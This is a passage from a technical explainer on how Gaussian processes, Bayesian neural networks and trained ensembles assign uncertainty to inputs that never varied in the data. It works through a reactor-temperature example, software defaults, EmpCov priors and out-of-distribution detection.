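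The standard deviation differs by a factor of ten between the first row and the last, but all three models fit the log equally well. The temperature difference between any two logged runs is zero, so the temperature factor in their covariance is exp(0) = 1 whatever ℓ is. The matrix K and the marginal likelihood are therefore the same for every ℓ. As with the slope in linear regression, another million runs at 80 °C would not change this. Held-back runs from the log can't distinguish the three models either, because the models make identical predictions for them.

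The signal variance S also limits the error bar. Its standard deviation never exceeds √S, whereas in the linear model it grew without limit as the temperature moved away from 80 °C. If the logged yields have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and S = 1 on the standardized scale, the model's uncertainty is at most 2 points at any temperature, including 300 °C. That limit comes from how much the yield varied with flow rate at 80 °C, which may have little to do with how heat affects the reaction.

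### Undetermined lengthscales when every input varied

A lengthscale can be undetermined even if its input varied. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, prove that, with the other settings of the model fixed, the marginal likelihood depends on the lengthscales only through the scaled squared distances between pairs of training points:

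(x₁ − x₁′)² / ℓ₁² + … + (x_D − x_D′)² / ℓ_D²

The distance between each pair of points depends on one linear combination of the D quantities 1/ℓ². Ten starting points form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 input dimensions, the lengthscales can always be changed in some way that leaves every distance, and hence the likelihood, unchanged.

The three runs from the rank check show this with only two inputs. They combined 3, 5 and 7 litres of feed A with 7, 5 and 3 litres of feed B. Whenever two runs differ by some amount in A, they differ by the same amount in B, so the log contains information about the sum 1/ℓ_A² + 1/ℓ_B² but not about the two terms separately. A candidate with 7 litres of each differs from the 7-and-3 run only in B and from the 3-and-7 run only in A. If ℓ_A is short and ℓ_B long, the model treats the candidate as similar to the 7-and-3 run and predicts a similar yield. Swapping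 the two lengthscales leaves the likelihood unchanged, but the prediction then follows the 3-and-7 run.

Tang and colleagues show that this is typical. A change in the lengthscales that leaves the covariances among the training points unchanged still alters their covariances with almost every new candidate. This can change the predicted mean or variance at those candidates, and therefore which one the optimizer chooses.

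With 100 inputs, the counting argument stops applying at 15 training points, which form 105 pairs. But Tang and colleagues also bound the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood separates nearby parameter values. If changing the lengthscales barely affects the distances between training points, the data contain little information about that change, even when the likelihood is not exactly flat.

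Their remedy is to fit one lengthscale for all the inputs. In one experiment, they deliberately made this assumption wrong by generating functions whose true lengthscales differed between inputs. The shared lengthscale still gave a higher predictive density on held-out points at every dimension and training size they report. They also ran full optimizations with 100 inputs, ten starting points and 1,000 evaluations. The shared lengthscale did better in 8 of 10 paired runs at each of three moderate levels of variation between the true lengthscales, although the difference at the highest of the three was not statistically significant.

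Separate lengthscales did better when the true ones came from a range whose top was 199 times its bottom. With that much variation, the extra flexibility outweighed the difficulty of estimating more lengthscales. Results on six more realistic tasks were mixed. The shared lengthscale did better in 9 of 10 runs on a simulated running robot but in only 2 of 10 on a 388-input tuning problem.

For the reactor, a shared lengthscale would give temperature the value fitted to flow rate. This borrows information between inputs, as the hierarchical prior on slopes does, and we can't test it with the log. The starting designs in these experiments varied all the inputs, so the results don't show whether the borrowed value works for an input that never varied.

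### Where the value comes from instead

When the likelihood is flat in a lengthscale, the fitted value must come from a prior on the lengthscale, often called a *hyperprior*, or from the numerical search used for fitting. Many programs use maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which maximizes the product of the marginal likelihood and the hyperprior. Tang and colleagues point out that along a direction in which the likelihood is flat, only the hyperprior can change this product.

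Hvarfner and colleagues proposed a hyperprior that many optimizers now use:

ℓ ~ LogNormal(√2 + ½ log D, √3)

They included D because the typical distance between random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a lengthscale that suits 2 inputs is far too short for 100. In their model, with a fixed lengthscale of 0.5 and 24 inputs, even 5,000 points were almost uncorrelated. Scaling the lengthscales with √D keeps the points correlated. They acknowledge that this assumes each input has a relatively small effect.

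The peak of this distribution is at about 0.205√D. If temperature and flow rate are the only inputs, the MAP lengthscale for the constant temperature is therefore 0.29, and the standard deviation at 90 °C is 0.97 (taking the uncertainty at 80 °C as zero). If the engineer adds 98 columns to the table, the lengthscale becomes 2.05 and the standard deviation falls to 0.24. The reactor's response to heat is the same in both cases, and neither table contains any evidence about it.

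The choice to use the peak also matters. The distribution has a long tail, with only about 4% of its probability below the peak. For two inputs its median is 5.8, twenty times the peak, and a lengthscale of 5.8 would give a standard deviation of 0.09 at 90 °C instead of 0.97. A program that took the peak of the same hyperprior expressed as a density over log ℓ would choose 5.8. For an input that varied a lot, the data would usually lead both programs to about the same lengthscale.

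### Software defaults

BoTorch, an open-source Python library for Bayesian optimization, uses this hyperprior by default in its standard single-output model. It starts every lengthscale at the hyperprior's peak, and the only constraint is a minimum of 0.025. When an input is constant in the training data, its lengthscale doesn't affect the likelihood, and the hyperprior has zero slope at its peak, so the fit leaves that lengthscale where it started.

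An earlier version of BoTorch used a different default kernel (Matérn) and a Gamma(3, 6) hyperprior that peaks at one third regardless of the number of inputs. If one of 100 inputs is constant in the training data, switching from the old default to the new one makes that input's most probable lengthscale about six times longer without any new data.

The units of a constant input can matter even more. The model works best when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, but it doesn't rescale them unless the user asks. BoTorch's usual rescaling tool, `Normalize`, learns each input's range from the data and leaves a constant input in its original units. Suppose the inputs are flow rate and the concentration of the catalyst, which the operators always added at 1 gram per litre. If the concentration is recorded in grams per litre, a move to 2 grams per litre is a distance of 1, and the model's standard deviation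 there is 1.00. If it is recorded in kilograms per litre, the same move is a distance of 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so a pessimistic optimizer would hardly penalize it.

The engineer can prevent this by giving `Normalize` explicit limits for each input. The limits then set the unit. Widening the temperature limits from 70–90 °C to 60–100 °C halves the scaled distance to 90 °C and reduces the standard deviation there from 0.97 to 0.72.

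scikit-learn's `GaussianProcessRegressor` fits lengthscales by maximizing the marginal likelihood, without a hyperprior. By default, it runs the search once, starting from the lengthscales the user set in the kernel. The likelihood doesn't depend on the lengthscale of a constant input, so the search leaves that lengthscale at its starting value. If the user requests extra runs from random starting points, the fitted value is the starting value of the run with the highest likelihood, which may be random. In scikit-learn 1.5, the default kernel had its lengthscale fixed at 1.0.

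### When a pessimistic optimizer leaves the observed temperature

An arbitrary error bar doesn't always lead to a bad decision. At a flow rate where the predicted yield at 80 °C is above the prior mean, changing the temperature lowers the prediction towards the prior mean and raises the uncertainty towards S. Both changes reduce the lower confidence bound. So if the optimizer can choose flow rate and temperature separately, and at least one such flow rate is available, it stays at 80 °C for every positive lengthscale. It would do so even with κ = 0, where the linear model with a zero-mean slope produced a tie.

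This supports the claim that pessimistic optimizers avoid settings without evidence, and common defaults help make it true. BoTorch standardizes the outputs and fits a constant prior mean, which usually falls within the range of the logged yields. The best flow rates in the log then normally have yields above that mean.

But suppose the engineer sets the prior mean to the yield of a newer plant, and the best prediction at 80 °C is 3 prior standard deviations below that. With κ = 2 and almost no uncertainty at 80 °C, the lower bound there is about −3 in those units. Far from 80 °C the model returns to its prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the bound is −2. The pessimistic optimizer now prefers temperatures that nobody has tried, because the prior mean is so far above the logged yields.

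The lengthscale determines whether the optimizer can get far enough from 80 °C. As the temperature moves away from 80 °C, the bound first falls to about −3.6 at 0.6 lengthscales, then rises back above −3 after 1.38 lengthscales. With a lengthscale of 0.2, the bound at 90 °C is −2.13, so the optimizer heats the reactor to 90 °C or cools it to 70 °C, where the bound is the same. With a lengthscale of 5, the bound at 90 °C is −3.18, so the optimizer stays at 80 °C. A search that only takes small uphill steps from 80 °C would stay there with either lengthscale, because the bound falls at first.

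The optimizer stays at the observed temperature if its best lower bound there is higher than the prior mean minus κ√S. A larger κ makes this condition easier to satisfy. In the example, any κ above 3 would keep the reactor at 80 °C.

The lengthscale also matters if the inputs are linked. Suppose that 80 °C permits only a flow rate with a predicted yield of 1.5, and that a faster flow, associated with a yield of 2.5 in the log, is now possible only at 90 °C. At κ = 2, the lower bound for the faster flow at 90 °C is −1.89 with a temperature lengthscale of 0.2 and 2.29 with a lengthscale of 5. The optimizer therefore stays at 80 °C with the shorter lengthscale and heats the reactor to 90 °C with the longer one. The decision changes at a lengthscale of about 1.2. BoTorch's default lengthscale exceeds this value once the model has 35 or more inputs.

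### Optimizers that seek uncertainty

Most Bayesian optimizers don't penalize uncertainty, because they choose which experiments to run and an uncertain setting can be worth trying. One common rule maximizes the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ. With κ = 2 and a predicted yield of 1.5 at 80 °C, the bound is 1.5 there and peaks at 2.5 about one lengthscale away. With a lengthscale of 0.2, the optimizer would try 76 °C or 84 °C next. With a lengthscale of 5, the peak is outside the permitted range, so the optimizer would try the edge, 70 °C or 90 °C.

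*Expected improvement*, another common rule, scores a setting by the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far. Many researchers believed that in high dimensions this rule wastes experiments on uncertain settings at the boundary of the search space. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that it does not when the model treats the observations as unrelated. The correlation ρ between the next setting and the best one so far must then satisfy

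ρ√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (y_max − c)/√S

where y_max is the best result and c is the prior mean. If the best result is 1.5 above the prior mean and S = 1, ρ has to be at least 0.67, which means a step of at most 0.9 lengthscales if only one input changes. They add that the rule may still go to the boundary when some lengthscales are very long, because a setting there then counts as close to the existing data.

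An exploring optimizer runs the experiment it chooses, which produces the missing evidence. Suppose a flow rate that gave a yield of 1.5 at 80 °C gives 1.4 in a nearly noise-free run at 90 °C. This result is about 16 times as probable under a lengthscale of 5 as under a lengthscale of 0.2. A yield of 0 would practically rule out the lengthscale of 5. Hvarfner and colleagues tested their hyperprior in such loops, where a poor lengthscale wastes some experiments before new data correct it. Their good results don't show that the default gives accurate error bars for an engineer who passes a fixed log to a pessimistic optimizer and builds whatever it recommends.

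## Bayesian neural networks on images with pixels that are always black

Real data also often has directions that never vary. In MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black (intensity zero) in every training image. Izmailov and colleagues used these images to study *Bayesian neural networks*, which have a posterior distribution over all their weights instead of one fitted value for each. These networks predict by averaging the outputs from many sets of weights drawn from the posterior.

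### Weights that keep their prior distribution

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer computes

z = φ(w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m + b)

where the x's are pixel intensities, the w's are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the likelihood. As in the nonidentified regression models, the weight then keeps its prior distribution, provided that prior is independent of the other weights.

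Izmailov and colleagues call pixels that are always black *dead pixels*. In a posterior sample, every weight on a dead pixel is a random draw from the prior. Ordinary training instead looks for the single set of weights with the highest posterior density, the MAP estimate. If the prior peaks at zero, the weights on dead pixels are zero in this estimate, so lighting up a dead pixel doesn't change the output.

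The same holds for any linear combination of pixels that has the same value in every training image, if the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance. To prove this, Izmailov and colleagues treat the bias as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. Subtracting a multiple of this input makes the combination zero on every training image. They then rotate the coordinates so that one axis points along the new combination. This leaves the prior unchanged because the prior has the same variance in every direction. The new axis therefore acts like a pixel that is always black, and the weight along it keeps its prior.

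A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, a filter, to every patch of the image. A corner pixel that is always black causes no problem because the same weights also act on bright pixels elsewhere. But if a combination of pixel values is constant across all patches of all training images, the matching combination of filter weights keeps its prior. Moving a digit sideways keeps these combinations constant, but adding random noise to every pixel changes them. In the experiments, Bayesian convolutional networks performed well on shifted digits and poorly on noisy ones.

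The same thing can happen deeper in a network, when a unit outputs zero for every training image. Given the weights of the earlier layers, the weights leading out of that unit keep their prior. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) points out that with very heavy-tailed priors, such as the Cauchy distribution, the network's average prediction may not exist if a unit is inactive at every observed input. The paper's remedy is to clip the posterior draws at a level estimated from the data.

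### Accuracy on corrupted images

Most methods for Bayesian neural networks only approximate the posterior, so a bad result might come from the approximation. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. They compared it with a single MAP network and an ensemble of ten. Most tests used corrupted copies of the test images, with noise, blur or fog added and the labels unchanged.

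In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of a larger network, a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The sampling ran on 512 processors and took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. On clean test images, the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. On the strongest level of a corruption called *pixelate*, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network.

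For a small fully connected network on MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Test images | MAP | HMC | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

To check their explanation, they projected the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training images, which are the eigenvectors from the rank check. Along components with little or no variance, the HMC weights almost exactly matched the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test images. Noise along the 50 components with the lowest variance hardly affected the MAP network but badly hurt the Bayesian one, while the two networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 with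 the highest variance. This is strong evidence for their explanation because the gap appeared only where it predicts one.

Taking more samples doesn't remove the problem. On brightened digits, accuracy was 22.3% with 100 samples and 23.4% with 1,200. Changing the shape of the prior on individual weights to Laplace, Student-t or other distributions helped on some corruptions, but none of these priors matched the MAP network on all of them.

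Small training sets leave more directions without variation. With 50 training images, the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

### An approximation that shrinks the uncertainty

The last column of the table is for *mean-field variational inference*, which approximates the posterior by a Gaussian in which all the weights are independent. Izmailov and colleagues explain why it copes better with noise. The exact posterior is wide along a never-varied combination of weights and narrow along others, and independent weights can't reproduce that shape. (They can for a single dead pixel, so there the approximation has the same weakness as the exact posterior.)

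In the catalyst example, after a hundred runs at 1 gram per litre, the exact posterior gave the first engineer's slope a standard deviation of 0.898. The best mean-field approximation has the right average slope, but its standard deviation is only 0.10. After a million runs, the approximation's standard deviation is 0.001, although the dose never changed. An optimizer that penalizes uncertainty would treat this small standard deviation as strong evidence about the effect of the dose.

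### Calibration

A network can lose accuracy and still report its uncertainty correctly. For example, a network that gets half its answers right and assigns each a confidence of 50% is well calibrated. Izmailov and colleagues also report the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the log-likelihood, which is higher when the network assigns more probability to the correct labels.

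On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small Bayesian networks were on average better than the MAP networks on both measures. Averaging over many sets of weights lowered the confidence of many wrong answers. But at high levels of corruption the ensembles were much better than the Bayesian networks, and on the strongest impulse noise and pixelate corruptions the Bayesian networks were worse than MAP on both measures. For the ResNet-20, the Bayesian network's average log-likelihood at the strongest level was slightly worse than MAP's. So the Bayesian networks lost far more accuracy than calibration, but their uncertainty was not reliable.

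Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good model's predictions should not be almost completely uncertain for a slightly noisy digit that people can easily read. That is reasonable for digits, because we know that a few grey corner pixels don't turn a 3 into an 8. We have no such knowledge about the reactor at 90 °C, so a wide error bar may be right there.

### Why linear models keep their accuracy

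Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. If the prior has mean zero, changing an input that was constant in training widens the error bar but leaves the predicted value unchanged, as with the reactor's temperature slope, because positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

A nonlinear function prevents this cancellation. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 from the ordinary pixels, and a lit dead pixel adds +3 or −3 with equal probability. The average input is still 1, but the unit outputs 4 in one case and 0 in the other, for an average of 2. Disturbances like this pass through the later layers and can change the predicted digit.

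Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general result for networks that output a number, such as a yield. If the other weights are limited in size and certain other conditions hold, then as a previously constant input increases, a ReLU network's average prediction eventually changes in proportion to that input, unless the average effect is zero.

This weakens the reassuring result from linear regression, where a zero-mean, independent prior on the slope was enough for a pessimistic optimizer to keep the reactor at 80 °C. Suppose a surrogate adds up the outputs of 16 ReLU units, and the log determines everything about them except their weights on one input that was constant in the log. Each of those weights has an independent prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Far from the observed value, each unit adds an average of 0.40 to the prediction per unit of change in the input, with a standard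 deviation of 0.58. With all 16 units, the prediction's mean rises by 6.4 per unit of input and its standard deviation by 2.3. The lower confidence bound with κ = 2 therefore rises by about 1.7 per unit, so the optimizer pushes the input as far as the engineer allows.

With only four such units, the lower bound would fall by about 0.7 per unit instead. It would also fall if eight of the 16 outputs were subtracted in the sum, because the average effects would cancel. The result of the optimization thus depends on the network's architecture and on output weights learned from other inputs, even though the prior on the constant input's weights is centred on zero.

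### The EmpCov prior

To make Bayesian networks more robust, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first-layer weights that they call *EmpCov*, short for empirical covariance:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

The prior covariance of the weights is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. Along a principal component with variance v, the prior variance of the weights is αv + ε. If the training inputs never varied in a direction, v is zero and the prior variance is ε, so weights drawn from the prior are close to zero in that direction.

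EmpCov made the fully connected networks on MNIST and the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 about as robust as ensembles. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It didn't help much with brightness or fog, which change the average intensity of the image. A different prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, helped with those.

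EmpCov assumes that a direction in which the inputs never varied has almost no effect on the output. In the corruption tests, this was the right assumption, because the corruptions never changed the correct label. The tests therefore didn't include any case where ignoring such a direction would cause an error.

The reactor provides such a case. Suppose that heating to 90 °C really lowers the yield by 2, but also permits a faster flow that raises it by 1. The log has measured the effect of flow accurately and contains no information about temperature. Compare a prior standard deviation of 0.2 per degree for the temperature slope with an EmpCov prior in which ε = 0.0001, or 0.01 per degree. If other uncertainty is negligible and κ = 2, the results are:

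| Prior on temperature slope | Penalty for 10 degrees | Predicted gain | Decision | True change in yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per degree | 4 | 1 | Stay at 80 °C | 0 |
| EmpCov, 0.01 per degree | 0.2 | 1 | Heat to 90 °C | −1 |

The optimizer using EmpCov heats the reactor because its surrogate assigns a standard deviation of only 0.1 to a temperature effect that is actually −2. If temperature had no effect, the same decision would have raised the yield by 1, and the more cautious optimizer would have missed that gain.

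*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) shows that EmpCov without the ε term is equivalent to multiplying the inputs by the square root of their covariance matrix and then using an ordinary prior. For centred reactor data, this turns 80 °C and 90 °C into the same input, which has the same effect as deleting the temperature column.

They also point out that an older method, Zellner's g-prior, does the opposite of EmpCov. It uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so the prior is widest where the inputs varied least. They suspect that the g-prior suits data whose informative inputs have very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative. If a direction has no variance, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the g-prior becomes infinitely wide in that direction, which brings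 back the problem of improper priors.

Variance can be a poor guide to importance even when the inputs did vary. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on patterned wallpaper, which may vary more than the digits and would then be given large weights under EmpCov. They also tested images in which ten added pixels encoded the correct label during training but not in the test. EmpCov reduced a fully connected network's accuracy in this experiment from 90.8% to 87.0%, because the misleading pixels had varied so much that the prior allowed them large weights.

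### Detecting unfamiliar images

Even if a Bayesian network misclassifies unfamiliar images, its uncertainty might help flag them. Researchers call this task *out-of-distribution detection*. A common score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The HMC networks that had done badly on corrupted photographs did well on this task. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty could identify photographs of house numbers. HMC scored 0.88 and an ensemble of 50 networks scored 0.85. Wang and Aitchison used the same HMC samples and found a larger gap, 0.87 against 0.79. A specialized method based on distances between internal features scored 0.99.

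These results support the claim that Bayesian uncertainty rises where evidence is missing. But images of house numbers differ from the training photographs in many ways, including along directions that varied in training, so the scores don't measure how well the networks detect a change only along a direction that never varied.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection with detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Its simplest example has only two hypotheses, which disagree at every input. Once the data rule one of them out, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however far from the data.

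They also studied infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and so allow exact calculation. With a squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty was low only near the training data. With the kernel that corresponds to a ReLU network, uncertainty didn't follow the data distribution in this way, and HMC on finite-width networks gave similar patterns. The poor detection therefore came from the prior rather than from an inaccurate approximation.

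D'Angelo and Henning suggest that generalizing well can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one example with a periodic true function, a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 with a squared-exponential kernel, though both figures varied a lot between repetitions. But the periodic kernel also gave low uncertainty far outside the data, which makes that uncertainty useless for flagging unfamiliar inputs. EmpCov involves the same trade-off, since it improves predictions in new directions through a prior assumption about how the function behaves there.

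Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is correct, so a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. They also argue that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs as familiar data accumulate, because the posterior narrows. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer on a fixed network got worse at detection as its training set grew, approaching the performance of a MAP classifier.

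The posterior keeps the width of the prior along any direction that never varied in the inputs to the Bayesian part of the model, so the narrowing argument doesn't apply there. The resulting uncertainty still isn't a reliable warning, because the modeller sets the prior's width and can make it small, as EmpCov does. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports that Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian ones with 5,000 or fewer training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10.

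Researchers have not settled which prior to use for unfamiliar inputs, and some recent work takes the opposite approach to EmpCov. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on both the new inputs and the training inputs, and that raises uncertainty far from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei report substantially better uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. To train the method without outside data, they simulate shifts by drawing small random samples from the training set. For the reactor, every such sample would contain only runs at 80 °C, so the model couldn't learn from them how much uncertainty to add at 90 °C.

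## Trained networks and ensembles: starting weights and discarded inputs

Sampling a large network's exact posterior takes too much computation for most engineers, so they usually train the network by gradient descent. If they want an uncertainty estimate, they train several copies from different random starting weights and measure how much the predictions differ. Such an ensemble has no explicit prior, but in directions the training data never varied, the starting weights take the place of one.

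### What a gradient step can change

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the training loss. A unit in the first layer computes φ(w·x + b), where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + w_m x_m. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one training example with respect to the vector w is

δ × x

The number δ depends on the prediction error, the later layers and the slope of φ, but the vector x is just the training input. Each step therefore changes w by a weighted sum of training inputs. After T steps,

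w(T) = w(0) + c₁x⁽¹⁾ + … + c_n x⁽ⁿ⁾

where x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ⁿ⁾ are the n training inputs and the c's are numbers. If a direction v is at right angles to every training input, then v·x = 0 for all of them, and

v·w(T) = v·w(0)

Training leaves this part of the weights at its random starting value. The argument works for any number of later layers and any loss that depends on the network's output. It also works with momentum, because momentum only adds up earlier gradients.

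If the engineer subtracts the average from the reactor's temperature column, the column becomes zero in every row, and every first-layer weight on temperature keeps its starting value. At 90 °C the column is no longer zero, so these weights add a random amount to each unit's input.

Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ,

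v·w(T) = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ × v·w(0)

where the superscript T is the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, 37% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. This is how the MAP networks on MNIST came to ignore the pixels that were always black.

### Exceptions to the argument

An input that is constant at a value other than zero is not at right angles to the data. Take the catalyst again, always at 1 gram per litre, with a yield of 3 and the linear model y = b + wx. Since x is always 1, the slope w and the intercept b receive identical gradients. Training brings their sum to 3 but never changes their difference, so the final slope is

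w = 1.5 + (w₀ − b₀)/2

where w₀ and b₀ are the starting values. If these have mean zero and standard deviation s, an ensemble has an average slope of 1.5, with a standard deviation of s/√2. At κ = 2, a pessimistic optimizer raises the dose to its limit if s is below about 1.06 and leaves it at 1 gram if s is larger. Weak weight decay removes the difference between w and b, and every member then has a slope of almost exactly 1.5. The members agree perfectly about the effect of a dose that nobody has tried.

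The choice of optimizer also matters. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides the gradient for each weight by a running average of its recent size. A weight on an input that is always zero still has a gradient of zero and stays where it started. But if the log always has twice as much of feed B as of feed A, every gradient is proportional to (1, 2), and plain gradient descent never changes 2w_A − w_B. Adam's first step is about the same size for both weights, so it changes this combination even though the log contains no evidence about it.

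Adam also alters the effect of a penalty on squared weights. If an input is always zero, the penalty is the only source of gradient for that input's weights, and Adam rescales this gradient to a step of about the learning rate η, however small the penalty is. With η = 0.001, even a weak penalty can shrink a starting weight of 0.7 to almost nothing within a few thousand steps. Variants of Adam that apply weight decay separately avoid this.

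If an input varied only slightly, the number of training steps matters as well as the number of runs. For example, with squared-error loss, an input variance of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves a linear model's slope only about 10% of the way from its starting value to the best fit in 10,000 steps. A larger log with the same variance wouldn't reduce the number of steps needed.

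Some engineers add random noise to the inputs during training to make a network more robust. For the reactor, this creates artificial runs at 79 °C and 82 °C that are assigned the yields measured at 80 °C. The network learns from them that temperature has no effect, which is the engineer's assumption, not a finding about the reactor.

### How strongly leftover weights affect a classifier

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) calculates how much these untrained weights affect a trained network. The network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU units and a single output, whose sign gives the predicted label. The first-layer weights are initially drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. Each output weight is set at random to +1/√m or −1/√m and then stays fixed, while gradient descent, on the full data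 or on random batches, trains the first layer. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused.

Consider an input in that subspace that activates k of the m units. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the output's gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If half of the units are active and half of the directions are unused, the lower bound is about 0.35 and the upper bound is about 0.71. For comparison, Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, expect an average gradient of around 1/√d on the path between two ordinary examples. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that would be 0.036, about a tenth of the lower bound.

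The guarantee is weak when only a few directions are unused. For one constant input, the stated probability is 6%, because a single leftover weight can easily be near zero by chance. An ensemble is then more informative than one network, since it samples that weight several times.

A large gradient at a point doesn't prove that the predicted label changes nearby, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a direction that changes it. They add up the unused parts of the weights, with signs chosen to excite the units that lower the output and suppress those that raise it. For any given input in the data subspace, moving along this one direction flips the prediction with high probability, with the label determining whether to move forwards or backwards.

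The proof needs many more unused directions than hidden units, a requirement Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their method. For 8 hidden units and 10,000 inputs, it needs about 3,000 unused directions. With 5,000 unused directions and two active units of the helpful sign, the theorem guarantees a flip within a distance of 64 times the network's output. An input vector whose coordinates are around 1 has a length of about 100, so this is not a tiny change. It is called small because, as the number of inputs d grows, the vector's length grows as √d, while the network's output on the least confidently classified examples grows much more slowly.

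Smaller starting weights reduce the effect in proportion. If their standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the gradient in the unused directions is at most 1/√d. Enough weight decay has the same result. Melamed and colleagues shrank the first layer's starting weights in three-layer networks, including one trained on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components. Attacks then had to move further outside the data subspace to flip a label, while attacks inside the subspace were almost unaffected.

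This is an improvement for a digit classifier, but as with the EmpCov prior, the improvement comes from assuming that the unused directions don't matter.

### Disagreement between ensemble members

Two networks with different starting weights have different leftover weights. Melamed and Caruana prove that the networks' gradients in the unused directions are nearly uncorrelated, with a cosine similarity of the order of 1/√ℓ. They use this result to explain the decisions of text classifiers. In their set of film reviews, 6,000 of the 32,000 dimensions contained nearly all the variance. They trained several networks and looked for words whose gradients were small and pointed the same way in every network. In their example, a negative review, this method selected phrases such as "poor story", while choosing words by gradient size selected neutral ones.

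This supports the opposing claim, because it means that ensemble members with ordinary starting weights do disagree where the data never varied. The amount of disagreement, however, depends on the training settings. Suppose the surrogate has the form that Melamed and colleagues studied, with flow and temperature as its two inputs and 10 °C as one unit of temperature. If half the units are active and none switches on or off along the way, the standard deviation across members at 90 °C is the standard deviation of the leftover weights divided by √2. Suppose also that heating permits a faster flow with a predicted gain of 0.8, and that the members agree at the logged settings. With κ = 2, the results are:

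| Starting weights | Weight decay | Disagreement at 90 °C | Penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1/d | None | 0.50 | 1.00 | Stay at 80 °C |
| Variance 1/(3d) | None | 0.29 | 0.58 | Heat to 90 °C |
| Variance 1/d | λ = 0.001, 10,000 steps at η = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.37 | Heat to 90 °C |

The second row uses the default variance for a fully connected layer in the deep-learning library PyTorch. All three ensembles can fit the log equally well, and few engineers would see choosing between them as making an assumption about how heat affects the reactor. If the engineer also trains the output weights, the disagreement is harder to predict, because output weights fitted to the effect of flow then multiply the leftover temperature weights.

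Training each member on a different random resample of the log (the bootstrap) adds no information about temperature, because every resample contains only runs at 80 °C. *Pseudo-Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the bootstrap measures errors from randomness in the data, whereas in a noise-free optimization problem all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the function.

### Putting a prior into an ensemble on purpose

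*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed a way to control this disagreement among ensemble members. Each member is the sum of a fixed random network, called the prior function, and a trainable network. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the data. The members then agree at the observed inputs, but elsewhere their predictions depend on the fixed networks and on how the trained ones generalize.

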